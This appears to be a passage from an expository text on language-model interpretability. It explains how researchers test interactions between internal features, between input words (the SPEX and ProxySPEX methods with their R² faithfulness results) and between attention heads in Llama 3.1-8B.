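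Interventions do not automatically show that two features multiply. In the "Aunt Sally" and antonym experiments, Kamath and colleagues changed one side of the match at a time, which shows that each side matters. Calculating the mixed difference would also require changing both sides together. The attention formula guarantees a product in the attention score, but not in the model's answer, which depends on softmax and many later steps.

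Nobody has written down the complete function that a language model computes, so researchers cannot check these explanations against it. A prompt may have a known correct answer, but that answer does not determine how the model should respond when a researcher removes an internal feature. The features are also estimates, because an autoencoder reconstructs the model's activations imperfectly, and people or other models write the descriptions.

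Luger and colleagues studied a head that attends from the second token of a year to the first. The model splits 1776, for example, into "1" and "776". Examples and QK attributions suggested that the head does this for all years from 1000 to 1999. This rule was plausible but wrong, because when they put each year into the same sentence, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986.

### Interactions between words in the prompt

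Interactions between input words are easier to test, because anyone can remove words and run the model again. But the interaction indices described earlier are limited to short texts, because longer texts have too many combinations of words. A text of 100 words, for example, has more than 75 million groups of five.

Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, rely on the assumption that only a few groups matter. They replace random sets of words with a blank token and treat the model's output as a function of which words remain. Give each word the value s = 1 if it is present and −1 if it is blank. Any such function is a sum of products of these values, each with a coefficient. If the output is 1 when two words are both present and 0 otherwise, for example, it equals

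¼·(1 + s1 + s2 + s1·s2).

SPEX finds the large coefficients without trying every group. It blanks words in patterns that merge many coefficients into a smaller number of sums. If the large coefficients are rare, many of these sums contain only one of them. SPEX then identifies the words in that coefficient's group by changing which words are blank. Switching a word between present and blank in every test reverses the coefficient's sign exactly when its group contains that word. An error-correcting code combines these switches so that SPEX needs far fewer tests than there are words. SPEX subtracts each coefficient it finds from the sums and repeats the search.

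In the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", additive methods give "never" and "fails" separate positive scores, while SPEX identifies the double negative as an interaction. SPEX also scales to about 1,000 input features.

Kang and colleagues measure faithfulness by R², the share of the variation in the output that an explanation predicts when random words are blanked out. A perfect explanation scores 1, and one that predicts no better than the average output scores 0. We can calculate the R² that additive explanations achieve for an output that is 1 only if all the words in a group are present.

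| Words in the group | Best additive explanation | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.43 | −0.90 |
| 4 | 0.27 | −3.27 |

Shapley values do badly because they predict too much when only some of the words are present. The best additive explanation avoids this but still misses most of a product of three or more words.

SPEX predicted the outputs up to 20% better than additive methods on film reviews and two question-answering tasks. Kang and colleagues tested each explanation on 10,000 new random sets of blanks, so this result is evidence for the change claim. However, the test texts were missing about half their words, and a model may treat such texts differently from ordinary ones.

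SPEX also needs many runs of the model, about 20,000 for 100 features. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces this number roughly tenfold. It fits boosted decision trees, like those of XGBoost, to the model's outputs and calculates the coefficients exactly from the trees. About 200 coefficients are enough to preserve the accuracy. ProxySPEX predicted outputs about 15% to 25% better than an additive model fitted to the same data. With few runs, SPEX often did worse than the additive model, so modeling interactions helps only with enough data to estimate them.

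ProxySPEX works because large interactions usually come with large coefficients for smaller groups of the same words. In tests on film reviews and image captions, more than 80% of the groups formed by dropping one word from an important group were also important. A word can have its own coefficient without having a separate effect. In the two-word formula above, each word has its own coefficient of ¼, although neither has any effect without the other. Exclusive-or has no such smaller terms, and boosted trees did poorly on a test function built from similar interactions among five features.

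Kang and colleagues also compared their results with human annotations, which mark the sentences needed to answer questions that require facts from several articles. SPEX recovered more of these sentences than other interaction methods, and in one text of 128 sentences its strongest three-way interaction consisted of exactly the three marked ones. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) objects that the annotations are a flat list, whereas SPEX reports logical combinations. The marked sentences are also the ones a person would need to answer the question, and a model could arrive at the answer differently.

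Explanations of wrong answers are harder to compare with human judgement. Kang and colleagues changed the trolley problem so that the trolley is heading away from the five people and there is no reason to pull the lever. Given the statement that one should not pull the lever, GPT-4o mini still rejected it 92.1% of the time. Using SPEX, they found a harmful interaction among both mentions of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever". They suggest that the model may be overfitted to the original puzzle. Varying the story while keeping these four words would test that explanation.

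### Interactions between attention heads

ProxySPEX can also treat attention heads as the features. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues switched off 5,000 random sets of heads in Llama 3.1-8B, chosen from the 96 heads in three neighbouring layers, and recorded the model's accuracy on 120 history questions. They used the results to predict which heads they could remove with the least loss of accuracy, then tested the reduced models on the remaining 111 questions. Removing the heads chosen by ProxySPEX left the model more accurate than removing those chosen by an additive model or the best of 5,000 random sets. Accounting for interactions therefore helped to predict the effect of interventions on new questions.

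The interactions were stronger in later layers, especially between heads in the same layer. Those heads run in parallel and do not receive each other's output, so their effects must combine at a later step. The experiment adds one such step by multiplying the output of the remaining heads to compensate for those it switches off. Each head's contribution then depends on how many others in its layer remain, so part of the measured interaction may come from the intervention rather than the model.
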